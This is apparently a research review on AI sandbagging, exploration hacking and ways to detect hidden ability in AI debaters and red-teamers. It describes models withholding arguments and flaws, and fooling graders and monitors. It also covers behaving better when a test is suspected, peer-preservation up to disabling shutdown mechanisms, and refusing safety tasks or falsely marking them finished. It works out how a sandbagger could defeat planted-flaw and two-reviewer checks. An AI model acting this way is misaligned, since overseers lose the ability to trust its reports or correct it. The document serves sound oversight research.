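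Competition may also add less than debate's supporters hope. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared a model trained against an adversary with a control trained without one. An independent judge preferred the first model's legal arguments 28 times and the control's 29 times, with nine ties. Strengthening the adversary between rounds led to an even split, 32 to 32. These samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

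Training can fail completely when the judge rewards the wrong things. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model on school maths problems by self-play, with an AI judge providing the reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy, but only by about 3 percentage points. A debater trained with a judge like the first one could try every kind of argument and still never learn to make a sound one.

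### Models that think about their own training

Researchers deliberately induced the sandbagging in all these experiments. Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in ordinary frontier models by varying how much they told the models about a supposed training run. Models that knew only that they were in training rarely did it. When the researchers also explained the stakes and supplied a strategy, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. In another version, 12 models had to find the information in files. An AI judge classified 18% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained little of the information and 23% when they contained all of it. Many models thought about the training but didn't act on it. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, so the rates may have changed.

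There are signs that newer models think about training without any hints. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for scheming. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more common later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training or future models. The model was protecting goals it apparently believed its developers wanted, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

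Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning during RL about what earns reward. OpenAI has observed similar reasoning by the end of RL aimed at improving capabilities. In some scenarios, the reasoning was so convoluted that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

The GLM-5.3 transcripts show a model connecting its current behavior with how training will change it, which is the first thing a deliberate exploration hacker needs, though none of them involves a debater withholding an argument. They also suggest a different way for training to fail, in which a debater makes its best arguments throughout training so that RL has nothing to correct, then holds back afterward. Its reward curve would look like an honest debater's.

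### What an exploration guarantee would require

Buhl and colleagues confront this problem in their 2025 sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They want to show that debate training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing how it argues. If honesty is the best strategy at that point, the debaters should be mostly honest. But a plateau in rewards doesn't prove that training has reached equilibrium, because debaters that avoid their best arguments will also stop improving.

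The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters aren't giving up high rewards by leaving strategies untried. An overseer would only have to decide whether a model could be earning substantially more, not whether it is scheming. The guarantee's value depends on the judge, because if the judge rewards bluffing, thorough exploration will make the debaters better at bluffing.

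Buhl and colleagues list six possible routes to a guarantee. One is to train a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. If this model predicts large gains but the debater has stopped improving, something is wrong.

Developers can also set a minimum for what a stronger critic should manage by letting a trusted model make many attempts and keeping the best. Suppose a trusted critic finds a certain flaw in 10% of attempts. In 16 independent attempts, it will find the flaw at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If a stronger critic still reports the flaw only half the time after long training, it is probably holding back. This method can't reveal a flaw that the trusted model would never find.

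In a third method, the overseer tests one debater, Alice, by freezing her and continuing to train the other, Bob, against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking. But if Bob is a copy that avoids the same arguments, more training won't make him find them, and Alice will pass the test. So Bob should be a different model, or at least start with examples of the arguments that the copies might be avoiding.

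One route is to try to explain the model's internal workings well enough to predict whether it stopped improving because it had reached an equilibrium or because it had failed to explore. Another is to use singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how a model's parameters relate to what it learns, to check whether a small amount of extra training data would raise the model's reward unusually sharply. Such a rise would suggest that the model had been avoiding something it could easily do.

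The last approach is to study model organisms and use the results to argue that exploration hacking is unlikely in the real model, for example because the available countermeasures reliably defeat it. The 2026 experiments are a start, but they don't yet support a guarantee. Jang and colleagues removed the resistance with examples of correct behaviour, which an overseer may not have for superhuman arguments, and Brown and colleagues needed to know which topic their debaters were sandbagging on.

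Better measurements of RL may also help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework might help show which pressures sustain sandbagging in a debater.

Buhl and colleagues are optimistic about this research, but say they don't know how to get a robust exploration guarantee by any route, and call this a major gap in their argument. They strongly expect that a solution will need new ways of looking inside models. They also think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to debate training reaching a good equilibrium, but call this view "mostly a hunch".

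## Tests for hidden ability

After training, an overseer may still not know whether a debater's mediocre arguments are the best it can produce. Researchers have several ways to test a model for hidden ability. They have tried them mostly on quizzes, programming problems and other tasks with answers that a computer can check, so each test needs some adaptation for use on debaters.

### A blinded search for sandbaggers

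The most realistic trial of these tests is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have, and the other three were benign. Cedar held back on a wide range of tests, while Oak held back only on hacking puzzles that required software tools. A second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and 50% or less for every benign model, and present evidence that a referee found clear.

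In the first round, the investigators had 160 working hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the two or three that coin tosses would get right on average. They suspected Oak, but also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

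Much of the trouble came from reading too much into ordinary behaviour. An AI tool used to analyse the transcripts flagged one benign model's score of 49.9% as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Another benign model was really a copy of the small trusted model that the investigators had for comparison. They expected more of it, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An overseer who expects brilliant arguments from a new debater could easily make the same error.

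The investigators also gave the models various new instructions, including some Bible verses, hoping that only sandbaggers would improve much. Benign models often improved just as much, even when the new text was unrelated to the task. So if a debater argues better after the overseer rewords its instructions, that is weak evidence that it had been holding back.

### What one demonstration did

In the second round, the investigators had another 80 hours and could train the models. For each test, they took one transcript in which a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus, solved a problem correctly. They trained the suspected model on that example many times, then gave it the whole test again.

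Cedar improved sharply on one test after another, and the investigators raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also narrowly cleared one of the benign models, lowering their estimate from 91% to 49%. But they wrongly cleared Oak. They ran out of time to train it on a hacking puzzle, and training it on other kinds of problem didn't affect its hacking, so they lowered their estimate from 93% to 49%. Overall, they got two out of five right.

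When the researchers later trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. So one correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models, provided it came from the right kind of task. However, the password that unlocked Oak's hidden ability raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain apparently had nothing to do with sandbagging.

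Models that weren't hiding anything also improved. One benign model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. In tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the moves.

### Removing sandbagging without proving it

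Because honest models improve too, a demonstration can remove sandbagging without proving that there was any.

Suppose that 5% of debaters are sandbagging, and the overseer accuses any debater that gains at least 10 points after one demonstration. Suppose also that this rule catches 95% of the sandbaggers but accuses 20% of the honest debaters. The chance that an accused debater was sandbagging is then

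(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 20%.

The training improved the debates, since all the debaters accused of underperforming on purpose now argue better. But it was a poor way to identify deliberate underperformance, because four out of five of the accused had not been doing it.

An overseer who only needs a good argument on a particular kind of question can remove the underperformance without proving that it was deliberate. Proof matters when the overseer has to decide whether to penalise the model or trust it on questions for which nobody has a demonstration. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to concentrate on removal for now, but they still want better detection, partly because developers need to know whether models are scheming at all and whether the removal worked.

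Training to remove deliberate underperformance can also fail unnoticed if a model performs well only when it recognises that it is in training. Taylor and colleagues point out that tasks with easily checked answers could help it recognise this, and demonstrations are easiest to write for those tasks.

Better performance may also come from a change that the overseer doesn't want. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that sandbagged because their instructions told them to. Training restored their performance by making them worse at following instructions in general, without giving them any real aversion to sandbagging. This side effect would be a problem in a debater, which learns from its instructions which side to argue. After such training, the overseer should check that the debater still defends the side it was given.

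### A correct demonstration of an argument

Tests can check whether a solution to a programming problem is correct, but there is no equivalent check for an argument. If the assigned side is true, a good demonstration might be a case that leads a judge to the right verdict by citing the evidence that settles the question. A persuasive case that relied on an invented quotation would be a bad demonstration, even if the judge reached the right verdict.

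If the assigned side is false, no argument for it can reach a correct conclusion. A demonstration of how to argue for it could then follow the standard courts set for lawyers with a hopeless case. The debater would raise the strongest honest doubts about the opponent's answer and make the opponent justify each step, without inventing anything.

Experts could write such demonstrations for questions they understand, including questions about work with planted errors. Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to produce an ideal example for open-ended work such as research. In their game, a stronger model supplied the examples, but an overseer testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to supply them.

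Examples written by a weaker author may be enough to bring out a hidden ability. In Jang and colleagues' experiments on exploration hacking, programming examples from a much smaller model restored the performance of even the most resistant sandbaggers. The models could already program, so the examples didn't have to teach them how. Competent criticisms written by a human might similarly get a debater to try harder, and the debater might then produce criticisms that their author would never have thought of. Nobody has tested this on debaters, though, and copying another author's style of reasoning could make a model that reasons at length worse at reasoning.

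The debater could also supply its own demonstrations by making its best cases for sides it likes, which would show its full skill. But Oak's hacking didn't improve when it saw good work on other tasks, and Brown and colleagues' debaters barely improved on health when they practised only other topics. Training on favoured sides might therefore leave the debater's arguments for rejected sides as weak as before.

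The demonstrations should cover the kind of question on which the debater holds back, but the overseer usually doesn't know which kind that is. A practical compromise is to write one demonstration for each kind of question in which the debater could plausibly have a stake. This assumes that one per kind is enough, as it was in the auditing game. The overseer should then test the debater on questions that aren't in the demonstrations. Otherwise the debater may repeat the argument it was shown, like the models that copied a winning game of tic-tac-toe.

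Measuring the improvement takes far more work than writing the demonstrations, because detecting a rise in win rate from 40% to 50% takes about 390 debates before training and 390 after. The overseer should also give the same demonstrations to a debater with no stake in the verdict, because benign models in the auditing game improved by at least as much.

### Scoring worse than a coin toss

Training on demonstrations shows that a model can do better, but not that it meant to do badly. The below-chance test, borrowed from clinical neuropsychology, addresses intent by checking whether the model's scores are too low to result from guessing.

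For n questions with two options each, the chance that a guesser gets k or fewer right is

P(X ≤ k) = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 100 questions, a guesser gets 30 or fewer right about once in 25,000 attempts. A score of 40 or below is much less remarkable, since it happens almost 3% of the time.

Checking for below-chance scores rarely produces false positives, but it misses most fakers. Suppose a model knows 80 of the 100 answers on a two-choice test and guesses the rest. It would get about 90 right if it tried. If it deliberately misses half of the questions it can answer, it scores about 50, the same as someone who knows nothing. To score 30, it would have to miss about three-quarters of those questions. Scores below chance are uncommon even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

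*Below-Chance Blindness* tested whether three small open models would score below chance when told to underperform deliberately. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, and every question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. Yet when they had to choose the answer they considered least likely, their scores fell as low as 2.4%, which shows that they could avoid correct answers.

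The third model, Llama 3 8B, did underperform, by favouring certain positions in the list of options. It gave the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, regardless of where the correct answer was. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) rotated the options to check whether this was a quirk of how the questions were written. The model chose the fifth option 51% of the time before the rotation and 50% after it. Its accuracy was 72% when the correct answer was fifth and 4% when the correct answer was first, compared with 38% overall when it answered honestly.

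An evaluator could easily check for a lopsided spread of answers like this one. But Cacioli found it in only one small model, and doesn't know how often honest models would show it under pressure. A more capable sandbagger that chose its wrong answers by their content wouldn't show it.

To use the below-chance test on a debater, an overseer could have it choose before each debate which of two objections to its opponent's case to use, one strong and one weak. A debater that couldn't tell them apart would choose the strong one about half the time. If it chose the strong one in only 15 of 50 debates, chance would be a poor explanation, because random choices would produce a score that low in only about one of every 300 sets of 50 debates.

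A debater might still choose the weaker objection through poor judgment rather than on purpose. For instance, it might always prefer the longer objection, which might usually be the weaker one. The overseer should therefore check whether the debater chooses well when it argues for sides it likes. The test also needs someone who can reliably rank the objections, so it works best on questions that experts already understand.

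In open argument, repeating a stock objection may be the closest equivalent to favouring one answer position on a multiple-choice test. A debater that responds to every proposal it secretly likes by asking for more research may be avoiding the effort of finding a plausible weak argument each time. Honest debaters also use stock objections, particularly when their side is hopeless.

### Adding noise to a model

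Adding a small amount of random noise to a model's parameters normally makes it perform worse. A sandbagging model might improve, because the noise could disrupt whatever makes it hold back before doing much damage to the underlying ability. Taylor and colleagues tried this after their auditing game ended. They divided a model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise, so a ratio above 1 meant some amount of noise improved accuracy.

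The ratio of the best noisy score to the ordinary score averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. A model that normally scored 40% would rise to about 44% in the first case and 42% in the second. The results varied too much for the difference to reliably identify a sandbagger. Part of the problem is that the best of many noisy runs will usually beat a single ordinary run by luck. Noise had typically doubled the scores of models that were sandbagging only because they were instructed to, which had made the method look much better than it was.

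Comparing a debater's win rates at eight noise levels, with 390 debates at each, would take 3,120 debates. The debater could also lose despite making a better argument, because noise can make its writing less coherent. An overseer would probably do better to search the noisy transcripts for strong arguments that never appear in the normal ones. Even one such argument is useful immediately, since another debater can present it to the judge. It also shows that a slightly altered copy of the debater can produce the argument, but not that the original left it out on purpose.

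### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes text, each part of its network produces numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in those activations, such as whether the model is pretending to be honest or pretending to be dishonest.

Probes were arguably the best method in the first round of the auditing game. They gave Cedar clearly higher scores than the trusted model on many tests, but the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the difference. Harmless habits of speech also set off the probes in a benign model. The probes didn't help with Oak. Taylor and colleagues had expected deception probes to be less useful on tasks like Oak's hacking puzzles, since a model can fail these puzzles without saying anything false.

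Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on a much larger scale in *Did you lie?*. They first used 31 open models that lied when a prompt encouraged it. They then trained 13 models to lie about something specific, including models that did badly on maths questions in English and denied it when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it recognises as honest. Guessing scores 0.50.

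| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's original statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on its replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A detector that works on one sandbagging model may miss another. Only an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning remained effective, scoring 0.82 on the trained models. But this judge had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other evidence.

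Debate creates an additional problem for lie detectors. In every round, an honest advocate assigned a false side says things it doesn't believe, so a probe for lying could flag advocates that are doing their job. A debater that leaves out its best argument may say only true things. A probe for debate would therefore have to detect holding back instead of lying. Researchers could train one by instructing a debater to argue as well as it can in some debates and to withhold its best point in others, with a mixture of true and false sides in both groups. Since that debater would be holding back on instruction, the probe might do as badly on a debater that holds back for its own reasons as the lie probes did on trained models.

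### Changing what the model believes about oversight

Researchers can tell a debater that the verdict is already fixed and see whether its arguments improve, but this test works only if the debater believes them. *Propensities Please*, from October 2026, describes a way to make such claims more convincing. Researchers write many fictional documents in which the claim is true and train the model on them until it treats the claim as background knowledge. They then compare its behaviour before and after the training.

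One experiment comes close to a debater withholding an argument. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 played a sales assistant, with instructions to care only about sales and to hide this whenever its developers might be watching. A customer asked whether there was anything to know before subscribing to a service with an awkward cancellation policy. When a notice said that monitoring was off, Kimi kept quiet about the policy only 11% of the time. When it disclosed the policy, its stated reason was usually that someone might be watching or that the notice might be part of a test. After training on documents that made the notice credible, Kimi kept quiet 90% of the time when the notice was present, while the rate without the notice rose only from 3% to 14%.

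For sandbagging, the researchers had to convince Kimi that a high score really would count against it. When Kimi merely read about this penalty, it deliberately answered 43% of the questions wrongly. After the document training, it did so on 96%. It never sandbagged on the same questions when nothing mentioned a penalty, before or after the training.

The document training might have created the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. To check, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B that another group had trained to seek reward. Its rate of withholding information rose from 9% to 33% after the document training. The ordinary version of GPT OSS showed no such change, and training on documents about an unrelated subject had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that most of the effect came from revealing an existing tendency, but they can't entirely rule out that the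 training changed that tendency.

A positive result shows that a model tends to behave differently depending on what it believes about oversight, but it doesn't show that any particular poor answer was deliberate. A negative result doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance, because the model may not have believed the documents or may not have cared about the incentive. The researchers also looked for naturally occurring examples, but none of the 13 open models they checked reliably hid bad behaviour from its overseers, so they had to create their own examples.

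For a debater, the documents could state that debates with a certain label are exercises whose verdicts nobody uses. The overseer would train a copy of the debater on them, so that the original isn't left with a false belief. If the label then led the copy to argue much better for sides it disliked, but only as well as before for sides it liked, the difference would be hard to explain by lack of skill or ordinary disbelief. A debater that was just saving effort would, if anything, argue worse under the label. The test only works if the judge can tell a strong case from a weak one.

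### Asking the debater to confess

The easiest test is to ask the model. Cooney and colleagues asked five known sandbaggers, including Cedar and Oak, whether they were trained to underperform strategically on certain evaluations. All five said yes, but two Llama models that nobody had trained to sandbag also said yes. Cedar and Oak were both built from one of those two Llama models, so their confessions were very weak evidence of sandbagging. Three other models without sandbagging training, one from Google and two from OpenAI, correctly said no.

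Training may make confessions more reliable. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe how OpenAI trains a model to follow its answer with a confession, which reports whether the model did what it was supposed to do. The confession's reward depends only on honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned for the answer, even if it cheated. The researchers expect the model to learn to confess honestly because honesty is easier than lying. If a false denial would fool the grader half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time.

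One experiment deliberately used a weak grader for both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the grader about the quality of its answers, but the accuracy of its confessions rose to nearly 100%.

Sandbagging was an exception to the general improvement. In that test, the model learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it seemed to make fewer full confessions. When Barak and colleagues read the confessions, they found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

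An overseer of debates can avoid some of these problems by asking the debater what it left out instead of why. If the debater names an argument, the judge can add it to the transcript and see whether the verdict changes, without having to determine the debater's motive. This also guards against a losing debater that falsely claims to have argued badly to get a rerun, since it would have to produce an argument good enough to change the verdict. But if the debater replies that it left nothing out, the overseer learns very little.

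The incentive to confess is also weaker for a debater with a stake in the verdict. Suppose a confession earns a reward C if the grader accepts it, which happens 90% of the time for an honest confession and 50% of the time for a false denial. Honesty then gains the debater 0.4C on average. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the argument it reveals will reverse the verdict, which would cost the debater 8. It does better to confess only if

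0.4C > 0.5 × 8,

so C must be more than 10. The overseer could lower this figure by acting on only a tenth of confessions, chosen at random after the debater has written them. The expected cost of confessing would fall from 4 to 0.4, and a reward of just over 1 would be enough. Most of the thrown verdicts would stand, so this makes sense only for practice debates, where the overseer wants to find out which kinds of question the debater throws. Even then, a debater that expected the overseer to replace it because of what it admitted would have another reason to keep quiet.

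## Checking red-teamers with planted flaws and second reviewers

Asking a red-teamer what it left out works only if it answers honestly, and usually no opponent can contradict it. A judge who treats its silence as a sign of safety needs another way to estimate how many flaws it didn't report. The overseer can plant known flaws and count how many the red-teamer reports, or have a second reviewer check the same material and compare the two lists.

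### Planting known flaws

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed planting errors in the early 1970s as a way to estimate how many bugs remained in a program. The overseer adds S known flaws to the material without saying which they are. If the reviewer reports s of them and n genuine flaws, the estimated number of genuine flaws is

N = n × S / s.

Suppose the overseer plants 20 flaws, and a red-teamer reports 15 of them along with 30 genuine ones. It caught 75% of the planted flaws, so the 30 it reported are probably about 75% of all the genuine flaws. That would make about 40 genuine flaws, with about 10 unreported.

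The estimate is rough because 20 is a small sample. A reviewer that catches 15 of 20 planted flaws could plausibly have a true catch rate from 53% to 89%, which puts the total between 34 and 56. With 200 planted flaws and 150 caught, the range would narrow to between 37 and 44, but few plans are long enough to hide 200 flaws. An overseer can get the larger sample by spreading the planted flaws over many plans.

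The method assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as genuine ones. If a reviewer reports a share g of the genuine flaws and a share h of the planted ones, the estimate is g/h times the true number. Planted flaws are often too easy to find. If an honest reviewer catches 90% of the planted flaws but only 60% of 40 genuine ones, the estimate will be about 27.

A sandbagger can widen this difference on purpose by reporting everything that looks planted. If it recognises all 20 planted flaws and reports them, but reports only 12 of the 40 genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine flaws is 12 × 20 / 20 = 12. The overseer therefore concludes that the red-teamer missed nothing, even though 28 genuine flaws are still in the plan.

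A red-teamer can hide one fatal flaw without recognising the planted ones. If it reports 15 planted flaws and 29 genuine ones instead of 30, the estimated total only falls from 40 to 39, because the formula gives a fatal flaw the same weight as a trivial one. The overseer should plant serious flaws of the kind the red-teamer might want to hide, and count them separately. An honest red-teamer that catches 80% of such flaws would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

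Realistic flaws are hard to invent, so the overseer could restore mistakes that somebody made in an earlier draft and later corrected. Whoever plants them must keep a record and remove them before anyone carries out the plan. The overseer also needs to know how many of the flaws an honest reviewer would catch. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a human expert ran AI safety experiments and sabotaged some of them. Auditors with AI help tried to find the sabotage but missed most of it. A low catch rate is therefore poor evidence of sandbagging unless reviewers with no stake in the outcome catch clearly more of the same flaws.

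### Comparing two reviewers

The two-reviewer estimate comes from a method for counting animals. In the 1890s the Danish biologist C. G. J. Petersen marked fish and released them, and in 1930 the American ornithologist Frederick Lincoln used a similar calculation to estimate duck numbers from the leg bands hunters returned. If 60% of a population carries a mark, about 60% of the next catch should carry one. Software engineers later applied the same reasoning to code reviews, treating the bugs one reviewer found as the marked animals.

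If two reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose Alice finds 30 flaws and Bob finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Alice found 18 of Bob's 24, or 75%, so her 30 flaws are probably about 75% of the total, which puts the total at about 30 / 0.75 = 40. Between them they found 36 different flaws, so about four remain. Allowing for chance, the total could be as high as about 45.

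This calculation needs no planted flaws, but it assumes that Alice is no more likely to miss a flaw when Bob misses it. This assumption is often false for honest reviewers because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Imagine 20 easy flaws that each reviewer catches 90% of the time and 20 hard ones that each catches 30% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 24 flaws, and 18 are on both lists. The estimate is 24 × 24 / 18 = 32 flaws in total, which suggests that two remain unfound when 10 do. Shenoy and colleagues saw signs of this too, since a large share of the sabotage escaped every auditor who looked at it.

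Reviewers with different specialities make the estimate too high. If Alice looks mainly for security holes and Bob for statistical mistakes, they might both find only six of the same flaws, and the formula would give 120.

Two similar models can defeat the method by withholding the same flaws. Suppose the plan has 50 flaws and both models withhold the same 10. On the other 40 they behave like Alice and Bob, so they report 30 and 24 with 18 in common, and the estimate is still 40. Together they have reported 36 different flaws, so the overseer expects 4 unreported flaws when there are 14.

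The method works much better when only one reviewer holds back. If Alice withholds a random half of what she finds, she reports 15 flaws, nine of which are also on Bob's list. The estimate stays at 15 × 24 / 9 = 40, but her catch rate on the flaws Bob listed visibly drops from 75% to 38%. Bob's list can also expose her if she withholds only serious flaws. Suppose six of his 24 flaws are serious, and Alice reports the other 18 but none of those six. If serious flaws are no harder to find than the others, this pattern would occur by chance in about one in 135,000 reviews.

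The overseer can also use planted flaws to check whether two reviewers miss things independently. If one reports 15 of 20 planted flaws and the other reports 12, independent reviewers should have about 5 × 8 / 20 = 2 misses in common. If they instead have five misses in common, they share either a blind spot or a reason to keep quiet, and the overseer shouldn't count them as two independent reviewers.

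### Models instructed to hold back

Most of the evidence that AI systems can hold back as reviewers or researchers comes from experiments in which they were told to. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025) gave Claude models 16 machine learning tasks, such as training a classifier to tell favourable book reviews from unfavourable ones. Some runs included an instruction to sabotage the work subtly or imitate a weaker model. A second model then read the transcript and rated how suspicious it looked, from 1 to 10.

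Claude 3.5 Sonnet could underperform without arousing suspicion only after it saw an example of successful sandbagging. The researchers also let it plan in secret by deleting its private notes before the monitor read the transcript. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could sandbag without an example. With one, it performed about as well as an honest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and looked no more suspicious, so it had hidden the improvement between the two models. Anthropic judged at the time that a human would still have noticed the sandbagging.

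A model that underperforms by imitating its predecessor would be particularly hard for an overseer to catch, because it would look like the weaker but honest models that people already know. It could also limit the imitation to safety work that is hard to check. But it would have to hold back consistently on related tasks, or someone comparing transcripts could notice the difference.

The same researchers ran a smaller experiment that is closer to assigned advocacy. A judge had to predict which of two programs would score higher on a task after reading the code, which it could not run, and a written argument for each program. Judges picked the worse program much more often when the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a deliberately weak argument for the better one. Exaggerating the case for the worse program had very little effect. A dishonest advocate could therefore do more damage by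 sandbagging than by exaggerating. Weak judges were the easiest to mislead, and weak monitors could barely recognise the sandbagged arguments. The results are preliminary, and the advocates had no debate training, which would have penalised losing.

Ward et al. (2025), in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT: Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D*, likewise found that AI research agents can aim for a set score below their true ability. Monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code but worse at detecting sandbagging. This is a problem for red-teaming, because a red-teamer that holds back leaves no faulty code for a monitor to find.

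### Models that nobody instructed

Tests without such instructions measure whether models hold back without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, simulated an AI research assistant working inside Anthropic (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). One model played the user and produced the results of the assistant's actions, while the model under test did the research. The tasks included writing training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and choosing monitors to watch a model's conversations. In some scenarios, the research would change the model that was doing it.

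The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but every one they checked by hand was a false alarm.

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example on the grounds that a model's self-preservation can be worth protecting. When they worked without a user, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it. An overseer who saw only that a review was complete could mistake such a refusal for a review that found no flaws.

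Results are much less reassuring when models review other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary assignments along with documents about their past dealings with another AI. All eight sometimes protected the other AI without being asked to, by methods that included making deliberate errors and disabling shutdown mechanisms. Rates were generally higher when the other AI had been cooperative. The highest rate was 99%, but that is the maximum across many conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often a reviewer would be lenient toward another model in normal use.

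Some models in the study graded other AIs as critics. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes critics that graded accurately when they thought humans were watching and adjusted the scores when they thought nobody was. Overseers fear almost exactly this failure from a red-teamer. A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, also found the tendency in the small open model OLMo-3-7B. It was about equally strong at each stage of the model's later training, although the type of misbehaviour changed.

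Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both the AISI tests and Potter and colleagues' study, so differences between models can't fully explain the contrast. The scenarios were very different, since Potter and colleagues gave models a specific AI to protect, with a history, whereas the AISI scenarios mostly threatened a model's values or autonomy. The AISI researchers also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of getting away with it, and their tests might not have made models that confident. The safest reading is that current models don't undermine safety work indiscriminately, but some will skew a review when another model's survival seems to depend on it. An overseer should be especially careful about letting one model decide whether another gets shut down or restricted.

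### When the red-teamer suspects a test

Planted flaws, like all these experiments, depend on the model treating the scenario as real. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports tests of recent models. In those tests, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Souly and colleagues' earlier tests, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17% of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36%. The scenarios differed, so these figures don't measure a trend exactly, but the difference is large.

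Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility of a test and then carry on as if the work were real, so mentioning a test doesn't show that a model believes it is in one. The suspicion matters if it changes what the model does, and there are signs that it now can. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they were tempted to cheat. Telling the models in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and cheating isn't the same as withholding a flaw, but a red-teamer that responded in this way would look far more honest in a labelled test than in real work.

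In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity and judged that in 43% of transcripts it had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Apollo Research had earlier found so much awareness of testing in Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further work, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*.

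A test is misleading if the model suspects it is being tested at different rates in tests and in real work, so the 96% figure alone isn't enough to judge a test. Suppose a red-teamer withholds every serious flaw it finds unless it believes the review is a test. If it believes this in 96% of tests but only half of real reviews, it will withhold 4% of serious flaws in tests and 50% in real reviews. If it is also suspicious in 96% of real reviews, it will withhold 4% in both, and the test will be accurate. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about suspicion that comes from the task itself. A request to weaken a model's self-preservation may sound like a test wherever it occurs. Artificial surroundings are worse because they help the model tell tests from real work.

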